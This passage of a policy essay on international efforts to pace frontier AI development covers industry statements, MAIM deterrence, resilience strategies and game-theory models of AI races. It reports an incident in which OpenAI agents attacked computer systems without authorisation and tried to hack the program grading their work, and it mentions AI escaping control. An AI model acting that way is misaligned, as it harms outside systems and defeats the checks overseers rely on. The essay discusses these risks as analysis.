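Less than three weeks after Plan A appeared, employees of the leading AI companies made a much smaller request. Their statement of 28 July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to control the speed of automated AI development, in which AI does a growing share of AI research. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explained that the signatories wanted to be able to slow down if it ever became necessary. The statement does not call for a stop or a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated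 research*.

SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, all from companies building frontier models. Willison (2026) reported 1,324 by early August, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signatories acknowledged that no laboratory could realistically slow down alone.

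So many signatures from inside the industry are good evidence that the worry is real, but weaker evidence that the companies would accept a binding limit, since the statement did not commit anyone to one. Verification tools would take time to develop, but governments could start on them before agreeing on anything else. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, recommended that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, did not expect the September talks to produce a treaty, but urged the two countries to discuss how to moderate the speed of development.

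### Amodei's three steps

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published in September, went further than the statement. Amodei had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. One of his two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down is that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, as it increasingly helps to build its successors. If he is right, the limits in the Scher draft would go out of date sooner than the draft assumes.

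His other reason was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that no one had asked them to attack, and tried to hack into the program grading their work. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He thinks even an extra year or two of safety research before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

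He proposed three steps, which governments and companies need not take strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
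3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and has since begun working with such evaluators. A company may therefore give more access than McBride and Thierer expected, at least to evaluators it trusts. This is not evidence that Anthropic would admit Chinese inspectors, or that a Chinese laboratory would admit American ones.

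Altman and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI business, responded favourably. The political scientist Dave Karpf was more critical. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agreed that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and objected to letting the industry police itself.

Amodei's goal differs from that of Scher and colleagues. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He proposed American legislation that would include limits on how fast AI can improve itself. He also restated his third step as safety coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". In May, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) had called it essential for the United States and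 its allies to stay ahead, and described chips as the most important ingredient.

Plan A offers China parity with the United States, with chips in both countries under joint supervision. Under Amodei's approach, the United States would ask China to slow down while continuing to deny it the best chips. Americans may find that easier to support, but China would have less reason to agree, and more to gain by cheating if it signed.

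## The cases for deterrence and for resilience instead of a treaty

Deterrence, unlike a treaty, does not need China's consent. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the great powers will hold each other back by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close to superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang now leads Meta's AI work. Other researchers think governments should focus on withstanding the shocks AI may bring, whoever builds it first.

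### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call their idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

The case for deterrence starts from the fear that a country that alone had superintelligence would dominate the others. It might invent weapons faster than anyone could respond to them, perhaps including some that could disarm a nuclear power. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, that an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia, because Russia and even America's allies would still be in danger if the Americans lost control of it. A rival therefore has a strong reason to stop the project before it succeeds.

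The rival would start with spying and covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run. If the project continued, it could move to open cyberattacks and finally to physical attacks on data centres. Each step would warn that worse could follow. Hendrycks and his co-authors deny that they are calling for attacks, but Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, found it unclear whether Hendrycks's paper was meant to predict this standoff or recommend it.

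Deterrence doesn't require a signed agreement because the means already exist. Intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it. Frontier AI depends on data centres that cost billions of dollars and are too large and hot to bury easily. Hendrycks and Khoja add that security at most laboratories is lax, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

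A treaty deters cheating by penalizing it, whereas the threat of sabotage reduces the expected gain. If G is the gain from cheating and a rival would disable the project with probability q, the expected gain falls to (1 − q) × G, so a 90 per cent chance of successful sabotage reduces it by 90 per cent. Sabotage requires no court or inspector, but the rival must notice the project in time and be able to stop it.

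Hendrycks and colleagues call a moratorium without verification "toothless", because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They do not reject all agreements, though. They want governments to discuss which projects each would find intolerable, and to build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Hendrycks and Khoja say the simplest form of MAIM needs no new treaty, but that more stable forms include verification and enforcement. They expect governments that fear sabotage to accept inspections more readily, so the threat of sabotage could eventually provide the penalty that a treaty needs.

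### The objections to deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence work, and doubt that AI meets them.

| Condition | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clear red line | A missile launch is unmistakable | Progress comes in small steps |
| Warning | The victim sees the attack coming | A project may be hidden, or its danger hard to judge |
| Attribution | The victim knows who attacked | AI could imitate another country's methods |
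| Ability to respond after an attack | Very likely to survive | Unclear |
| An effective response | Very likely to succeed | A damaged project may move or rebuild |
| Control of the technology | Very hard to lose | An AI system might escape control |
| Shared understanding | Both sides know the rules | Governments have not adopted the idea |

A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows why the power to retaliate matters so much. Suppose a first strike would disarm the enemy with probability π. Success is worth V to the attacker, failure brings a war that costs D, and the attempt itself costs I. The strike pays only if V is greater than

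V* = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π.

If the war would mean a loss of 100 and the attempt almost no loss, a strike with an even chance of success is worthwhile only when V is above 100. With a one-in-ten chance, V has to exceed 900. Weapons that can survive an attack push π towards zero, so each side can safely wait. The paper assumes that no such protection exists in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most mental tasks. A country that built and controlled AGI first would dominate everyone else, and if it lost control, its rivals would share the disaster.

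Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the nuclear comparison is only a teaching aid. MAIM relies on stopping a project early, which they compare to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. It does not require the victim of an attack to retaliate, or even to know who attacked. This answers some of the objections in the table, but a government would still have to decide what to attack, find it and avoid starting a war.

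#### Where to draw the line

Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at fully automated AI research, in which many AI systems design their successors without human help. They also argue that a red line can be somewhat vague. For example, American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly how destructive the attack would have to be.

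However, the step from assisted to automated research may be harder to recognise than a nationwide power cut. Amodei's account of AI increasingly helping to build its successors suggests that companies are already approaching that step gradually. David Abecassis, a co-author of the Scher draft treaty, has argued that the last stage might take only days or weeks, too little time for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years, and that governments could agree on an earlier threshold if necessary.

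#### Whether a rival would see it crossed

In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes two mistakes a government could make. It might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, conclude that China was rushing towards superintelligence, and attack. Or its spies might miss an important new model design, and it would act too late. Watching data centres would not rule out either mistake, since progress also comes from better methods, which is partly why DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025. If each country expects the other to attack on suspicion, each has a reason to strike first.

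Hendrycks and Khoja respond that these dangers come with any race to superintelligence, whether or not governments adopt MAIM. They are probably right that the uncertainty would exist anyway, but a policy of sabotage gives a nervous government one more reason to act on it. The transparency they propose would help, but it would require some of the consent that deterrence was meant to do without.

#### Whether the threat would lead to war

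In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, written for the research institute RAND, Mazarr doubts that the threat is credible, arguing that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He and two colleagues had earlier warned that MAIM could produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Wildeford and Delaney add that America's 2018 nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. China's leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

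Hendrycks and Khoja regard a country that tries to dominate all others as the aggressor, and sabotaging it as self-defence. They concede that few people see AI development this way, but expect attitudes to change as governments understand the stakes.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, take a position in between. They doubt that either country would go to war with a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research, especially while many officials regard superintelligence as science fiction. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again if it saw that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. They also fear that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. If they are right, the threat is least believable early on, when sabotage would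 be safest, and becomes believable only when little time is left to avoid a war.

Better security could make this worse. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore warn against protecting projects in ways that a rival would see as a drastic escalation. American security advice conflicts with this warning. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), for example, recommends a national strategy to deter the theft of model weights and attacks on American AI infrastructure, with responses such as economic sanctions. Such a strategy would discourage some of the sabotage that MAIM relies on.

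Mazarr and his colleagues raised another problem, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A country that gives in to the threat of sabotage loses its AI project, but a country that ignores the threat and is attacked loses much the same thing, so it may as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage would still slow the project and force the country to spend money on defences. Carrying on would also reveal the country's intentions and give others time to consider stronger measures.

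### A race without a finish line

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) question the assumption that a country can win the AI race. They argue that military AI has no clear endpoint like the Moon landing in the space race, because each side keeps adding capabilities and rivals soon copy them. A country could turn a temporary lead into a permanent victory only by conquering its competitor, destroying the competitor's ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation. Arbel and Tokson think politicians who talk of winning should say openly whether they mean one of these.

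Arbel and Tokson also doubt that anyone can win a lasting victory in the AI business. Customers can switch between models, and many care as much about price or speed as about intelligence. AI that improves itself might give its owner a more durable lead, but they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to limit it.

The belief in a race may do harm even if it is wrong. When one country invests to protect itself, the other sees a threat and invests more, which seems to confirm the first country's fears. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that governments and companies also use the race as a reason to drop safety rules at home, and that the race reduces international agreements to statements of principle. In September, Trump expressed reluctance about new guardrails, which fits this pattern.

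Arbel and Tokson want the United States to regulate AI as it regulates medicines or cars, by weighing costs against benefits. It would still invest in chip design, data centres and power generation, and try to sell the safest and most reliable AI as well as the most capable. They argue that a measured pace of development and international agreements on military AI become realistic once governments stop treating AI as a race with a finish line.

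Their argument is weakest on superintelligence. They accept that it could bring enormous strategic advantages, and oppose racing towards it mainly because no one knows how to make it safe. A government more confident about safety could accept almost everything else they say and still want to build it first.

### Resilience at home

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they expect people and organisations to set the pace at which it transforms society. An AI system might discover a drug in days, but clinical trials would still take years. They criticise technology executives for ignoring such obstacles, and some of the industry's fiercest critics for relying on slower AI progress as the main protection. Narayanan and Kapoor had made a similar case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal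 Technology*, which compared AI to electricity and the internet.

They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and plan to test for it regularly. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they do not want to rely on limiting who has them. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks, and want governments to reform institutions such as drug regulators so that society can adapt faster.

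These delays protect people better from some dangers than from others. Cyberattacks, unlike new medicines, do not need a regulator's approval. In the incident that alarmed Amodei, OpenAI agents attacked outside computers without having to wait for any institution to change.

Mazarr offers a more detailed programme for national security. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with large gains in some fields long before others, so that no single moment gives one country complete control. He would have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also:

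- watch foreign AI programmes closely and learn to trace the source of AI attacks;
- keep investing in AI so that it does not fall far behind;
- spread out, hide and defend its AI infrastructure;
- strengthen cybersecurity, train the population, and prepare essential services to keep working during a disruption.

Two other RAND papers support parts of this programme. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to prepare for whatever course AI takes, without making victory or a slower pace the goal. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, judges success by the benefits a country gains from AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. The paper's findings include the possibility that a country that loses the race to advanced AI could later pull ahead because it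 copes better with failures.

Most of these measures would work even if other countries cheated, which is their main advantage over a treaty. They could also make a treaty easier to keep, because a country gains less from a secret advance if its rivals can withstand the result. But scattering data centres and hiding them from attackers would also hide them from inspectors, and the treaty proposals depend on counting chips in known places. Resilience would offer little protection if superintelligence arrived suddenly or escaped human control. Mazarr acknowledges that a single decisive threshold could change his assessment.

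### Six questions that divide the positions

The disagreements come down largely to six questions of fact:

1. **Does being first pay enough to make cheating worthwhile?** Dodge and Hochberg and the supporters of MAIM think a lead could decide the balance of power, while Arbel and Tokson expect rivals to catch up.
2. **Do market and command economies keep treaties differently?** Sceptics expect only the United States to obey a treaty, while supporters would rely on inspectors in both countries.
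3. **Can governments classify AI tightly enough for a rule to hold?** The Scher draft counts FLOP, Plan A sets a ceiling on capability, and MAIM needs a recognisable point at which AI research becomes automatic.
4. **How fast does AI spread across borders?** Export controls work best if it spreads slowly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan plan for a world in which many people have powerful models.
5. **Would anyone find a secret AI project?** Plan A's creators expect to locate nearly all existing chips, but Arnold doubts that spies could judge a rival's progress reliably.
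6. **What could other countries do about one they caught cheating?** The proposals range from sanctions to sabotage and military strikes, and each works only if it comes before the cheat is too powerful to stop.

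## Does being first pay enough to make cheating worthwhile?

A government that secretly broke an AI treaty would mainly want the first-mover payoff, which makes up most of G in the earlier formula. In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, the size of this payoff affects what a treaty has to do. The treaty has to catch and punish cheats if the payoff is large compared with the dangers of racing, but if the payoff is small, it may only have to convince each side that the other is holding back.

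### Two versions of one game

Suppose countries A and B must each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or hold back. The numbers below are invented. The first in each pair is what A gets and the second is what B gets.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If country B holds back, country A gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and nothing by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher developed at RAND in 1950. Promising to hold back does not solve it, because each country would still gain 2 by breaking its promise if the other kept to it.

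Now suppose that if either country races, there is a 30 per cent chance of a disaster in which each loses 10. Each then loses 3 on average unless both hold back.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, −3 | −2, −2 |

If B holds back, A now does better by holding back too. If B races, A still does better by racing, since it faces the danger anyway and doesn't want to lose the race as well. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or a coordination game. It has two stable outcomes, one in which both countries hold back and one in which both race, and both countries prefer the first.

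A country could gain 2 by racing while its rival held back. Once the expected loss from disaster, c, is greater than that, A's best choice starts to depend on how likely it thinks B is to hold back. A should hold back if it puts that chance above 1 / (c − 1), which is one half when c is 3 and one quarter when c is 5. A therefore needs less confidence in B's restraint when the race is more dangerous.

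In the trust dilemma, inspectors only need to make each government confident enough that the other is complying, because G is below zero as long as the other complies. In the prisoner's dilemma, even perfect inspection achieves nothing without a penalty for cheating.

### How large the payoff has to be

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study, worked out where one game turns into the other. In their model, two identical countries choose at the same moment between a normal and an accelerated pace. One of them will build AGI first and receive F, while the other receives S, the smaller benefit of adopting it later. A country at the normal pace has a chance x, below one half, of beating one that accelerates. If either accelerates, both pay an expected cost c for the added danger. The countries are in a prisoner's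 dilemma when

(0.5 − x) × (F − S) > c.

If coming first is worth 100 and coming second is worth 20, both invented values, a country that accelerates alone and raises its chance of winning from 50 to 80 per cent gains 0.3 × 80, or 24. An expected loss of 15 from the added danger would not stop the race. But if the loser could copy most of the winner's technology and receive 70, the gain would fall to 9, and the same danger would be enough to make restraint stable. The incentive to cheat therefore depends on the gap between first and second place, which can be small even if AGI is enormously valuable.

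Abraham and colleagues also considered a longer contest, in which AGI might arrive in any round and both countries benefit from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. They can agree to go slowly, and to race from then on if either speeds up. This threat can keep both to the agreement if AGI is probably still many rounds away and going slowly together leaves both better off than racing. When AGI seems close, a country that cheats has little future cooperation to lose. A treaty that governments sign early may therefore be easier to keep than one they sign at the last minute, though the threat works only if they can detect a breach.

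The model simplifies in ways that could change the answer. It assumes that both countries have the same payoffs and the same view of the danger, and that one country racing is as dangerous as two. Abraham and colleagues add that a follower might benefit from the leader's efforts. If that benefit were large enough, coming second could be better than coming first.

### What makes competitors take more risk

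The RAND model treats the danger as fixed, but in practice a competitor decides how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team has a random level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, the resulting disaster is equally bad for everyone.

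Armstrong and colleagues then varied the number of teams, what the teams know, and their enmity, which measures how much each would mind a rival's success. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The table applies their formulas to a case where differences in skill can be up to twice the advantage from dropping all precautions.

| Teams and enmity | Risk if no team knows any team's skill | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
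|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Enmity between teams increases the risk because it makes losing worse. Adding teams usually increases it too. But when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own, more teams can reduce the risk, because the winner is more likely to be a highly skilled team that can take precautions and still win. More surprisingly, knowing more about the teams' skill can also increase the risk. A leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut precautions, whereas a team that knows nothing about anyone's skill can't tell whether cutting them would help.

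This result may count against a treaty, because inspections show rivals how close they are, but it rests on Armstrong and colleagues' assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) allows for luck and finds that full knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when a small lead makes victory very likely. When luck matters more, openness reduces the risk, because countries that discover they are far apart compete less. A race in which small leads decide the outcome is also usually more dangerous in itself.

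Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the American missile programme of the late 1950s as an example of how ignorance of a rival's strength can speed up an arms race. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, with hundreds of long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. When American officials learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

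Falling behind may also create pressure to take risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants' choices between safe and unsafe development depended on their position in the race and on what had happened earlier in the game. Once the analysis accounted for these factors, participants' general attitude to risk did not significantly predict their choices. The finding comes from exploratory analysis, and governments may not behave like volunteers in a game. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a theoretical study, suggests that a lagging state will often be careful. If its rivals are only moderately hostile, or it is not very capable, it does not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

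### Paying a rival to stay out

A leader can also change the payoffs. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) showed that a leader may be able to keep a follower out of the race by sharing some of its discoveries. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear technology and also helps countries with it.

In the model, two states do AI research, and any discovery might produce transformative AI, which would change the balance between them. New technology sometimes causes accidents that hurt both. Under the deal, the follower stops its research and the leader hands over an older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either breaks the deal, both go back to racing.

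Paying a rival often works less well than sharing technology with it. A leader that paid but shared nothing would pull further ahead every year, until the rival could no longer threaten to catch up and the leader had no reason to keep paying. The rival can foresee this and may refuse the deal. Sharing technology keeps the rival close enough for its threat to remain believable.

Stafford and Trager also tested the deal without full verification. In one version, the leader cannot see whether the follower is doing secret research. For some parameter values the follower still complies, because secret research costs money and might cause an accident that exposes it, while the leader's older discoveries are free. In the other version, the follower cannot see what the leader has discovered, so the leader hands something over on a fixed schedule, which can also work. However, the deal fails for other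 parameter values, and in each version only one country lacks information about the other.

Whether the deal works also depends on how far ahead the leader is. In one numerical example, it works only when the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the leader is only one ahead, the follower would rather race, and if the leader is three ahead, it would rather stop sharing.

For the United States and China, the hardest part of such a deal would be getting the follower to accept that the leader will reach transformative AI first, in return for a steady supply of less advanced technology. A government might agree if it expected to end up somewhat poorer or weaker, but probably not if it expected to be at the leader's mercy. The deal would also require the leader to share technology, while Washington has chosen to restrict exports.

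### Is a race to superintelligence self-defeating?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are reasons not to race. For the sake of argument, it accepts two assumptions that supporters of an American race rely on: that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. It then describes three dangers that follow from these assumptions.

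- **War.** If an American project threatened to make China's nuclear weapons useless, China would have good reason to attack it first. The United States could avoid this if China did not understand the threat, but then there would be no race to win. It could try to keep the project secret, which its size makes unlikely to succeed. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, but that would mean a close race with no time to spare for safety.
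- **Loss of control.** A lead is decisive only if AI improves so quickly that rivals can neither catch up nor interfere. Such rapid improvement would also leave researchers very little time to make the system safe, and a system able to defeat the world's armies could defeat the one that built it.
- **Power at home.** Whoever controlled the system would have the same advantage over other Americans as over China, so a race to protect democracy might end it.

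They conclude that the two countries are in a trust dilemma, like the second game above. In their illustrative numbers, each country gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and nothing if it holds back alone. With those numbers, a government should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. This is why they think verification could be far from perfect and a treaty might need little enforcement. They accept that political will is a bigger obstacle than technology.

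This argument depends mostly on the payoffs, and another of their examples shows how easily the answer can change. Suppose Washington believes that it has a 90 per cent chance of controlling superintelligence, and that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it. Washington regards that outcome as equally disastrous whether or not China controls the system. Building superintelligence then carries a 10 per cent chance of disaster, compared with 20 per cent for holding back, so Washington builds it. To change that decision, a treaty would have to bring the perceived chance of a Chinese breakout below 10 per cent. If Washington were 99 per cent confident of control, the treaty would have to bring it below 1 per cent, which would be very hard for inspectors to achieve.

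One side's confidence that the risk is low is enough to spoil a treaty. In the second table above, suppose that B's leaders think the expected loss from disaster is only 1. They will race whatever A does. Even if A's leaders understand the danger, they will race too if they know what B's leaders believe.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* takes this objection further. If a rival loses control, a country that waited suffers the disaster too. So when the winner takes everything, the danger is the same whether a country races or waits, and it cancels out. This is correct for a government that is sure its rival will race, but it does not show that the government should be sure, and a good treaty would give it reason to doubt. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives more reason to hope that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. It treats the winner's advantage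 and the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence as separate quantities, and describes how doubt about who would win might deter a front-runner that would otherwise race.

Katzke and Futerman also assume that governments want only to be safe. A government that wanted to dominate its rivals would place more value on racing while they held back, which could turn the trust dilemma back into a prisoner's dilemma. Their argument is strong against anyone who thinks racing is the safe choice, but much weaker as a prediction that governments will hold back, because that depends on whether leaders on both sides believe superintelligence would be hard to control.

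### Would a lead be decisive?

A lead would be decisive in Katzke and Futerman's sense only if AI improved in a sudden leap and could overcome nuclear deterrence. The best evidence for a leap is that AI is speeding up AI research. Rendall and colleagues explain how each generation of AI could help engineers build a better one. They think the early stages of this process may already be visible, because AI coding agents now play a crucial role in AI engineering.

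Amodei's account of faster progress since the summer of 2026 supports the same conclusion, because a lead of a few months is worth more when AI improves faster. But the leader gets further ahead only if its rivals cannot speed up too.

Faster research does not translate directly into military power. Sceptics cited by Rendall and colleagues point out that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before anyone can use them. AI's growing role in its own development makes a decisive lead more plausible, but does not show that any country is about to gain one.

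Commercial evidence suggests that an early lead in AI may not last. A telephone network becomes more useful as more people join it, and this network effect can protect a leading company for decades. AI models have much weaker network effects, because a good answer is just as useful to someone whose friends use a different model. This supports Arbel and Tokson's view that no company is likely to dominate the AI market permanently. It is weaker evidence about military power, which doesn't depend on keeping customers.

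Military experts disagree about whether advanced AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. Rendall and colleagues describe fears that it could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that nothing gets through. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat such attempts, and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. Others expect spies to wipe out any lead in AI. Rendall and colleagues point out that even a mistaken fear of a first strike could make governments quicker to fire in a crisis.

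The closest historical case is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons, which lasted from 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. The monopoly did not give the United States control over the Soviet Union, which tightened its hold on eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin in 1948. Soviet spies obtained much of the American design, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied it.

But the United States had only about nine atomic bombs in mid-1946, and it chose not to use its monopoly to stop the Soviet programme by force. Nuclear weapons also could not design better weapons, whereas advanced AI might design better AI. The case shows that a country can hold a large technical lead without gaining lasting dominance, but it does not show that this would be true of every lead.

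A government acts on its expectations, which may be wrong, so fear of coming second can start a race even if no rival is close behind. In 1939, Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to take the possibility of a German bomb seriously. In 1947 he said that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb," as Emery-Xu and colleagues recount.

### The Baruch Plan

The American monopoly also led to the first serious attempt to put a decisive technology under international control. On 14 June 1946, Bernard Baruch, a financier representing the United States, presented a plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage every potentially dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mines, and inspect the rest. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. Once the system was working, the United States would stop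 making bombs and dispose of those it had.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the same steps in the opposite order. Countries would first sign a treaty banning atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months of its taking effect. They would work out controls afterwards, and the veto would stay.

Each side was asking the other to take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up its own programme while the Americans still had their bombs. If the plan had then collapsed, the United States would have been years ahead. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have given up its bombs without knowing whether the Soviet Union was building some. In July, during the talks, the United States tested two more bombs at Bikini Atoll. The commission approved Baruch's approach in December by ten votes to none,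 with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent and went no further.

It is unclear whether the two countries were in a trust dilemma, in which both would have accepted a world without nuclear weapons. If they were, a better sequence of steps might have helped. But Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and he may have wanted the bomb whatever the Americans offered. In that case, no sequence would have worked. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute, which supports this more pessimistic reading.

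The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty later succeeded with a much less equal bargain, in which the nuclear powers kept their weapons and other countries received help with civilian technology. Stafford and Trager see this as the kind of deal their model describes, with followers close enough to be worth compensating but not close enough to prefer a race. An AI treaty between the United States and China would be more like the Baruch Plan, because it would have to restrain the leader as well. The two governments would have to agree whether China opens its data centres before or after the United States relaxes its chip controls, and whichever moved first would be exposed if the other did not follow through.

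### What would show that the payoff is large or small

Governments could learn more about the payoff by watching how leads behave as AI takes over more of its own development.

| What to watch | Evidence of a large payoff | Evidence of a small payoff |
|---|---|---|
| How long rivals take to match a new capability | The delay stays the same or grows while progress speeds up | The delay shrinks as fast as progress speeds up |
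| Automated AI research | Each advance makes the next one come sooner | Shortages of chips, electricity or time for experiments slow it down |
| Nuclear deterrence | AI reliably finds submarines and mobile missiles | Countermeasures keep them hidden |
| A rival's benefit from coming second | Copied models stay well behind | Copying gives rivals most of the value |

Measuring a lead in months can be misleading when the pace of progress changes. Suppose progress becomes seven times faster and a rival goes from six months behind to three. The leader's advantage has grown, because those three months contain as much progress as 21 months did before. For the advantage to stay the same size, the rival would have to be less than a month behind.

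The measurements may also come too late. Companies have more capable systems in-house than they have released, so rivals see an advance only after a lag, which *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes in its model of an AI race. Even competitors in one country struggle to restrain themselves under such conditions, and in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), one laboratory's restraint does not slow the race. If a lead grew inside a closed laboratory, rivals could still appear to be keeping up in public releases, and a government relying on those releases would think the gain from cheating was small after it had become large.

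## Do market and command economies keep treaties differently?

Game theorists usually treat each country as a single player, but a government that decides to hold back on AI must still make its own companies do so. In a market economy, private firms make most decisions about investment and production, while in a command economy the state makes them. Greater state control over laboratories may make it easier for a government to keep its promise, but also easier to hide a breach if it decides to cheat.

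### Two mixed economies

Neither the United States nor China is a pure market or command economy. China's leading AI developers include private companies such as DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, and Alibaba, which has shareholders around the world. They compete hard with each other, but much of the money in Chinese technology comes from the state. China Money Network's *Beijing’s Growing Influence in Tech Investments Reshapes China’s Innovation Landscape* (2026) reported that state-linked investors supplied over 90 per cent of the capital in China's private equity market in 2022, up from 79 per cent a year earlier. That figure covers all industries, not only AI.

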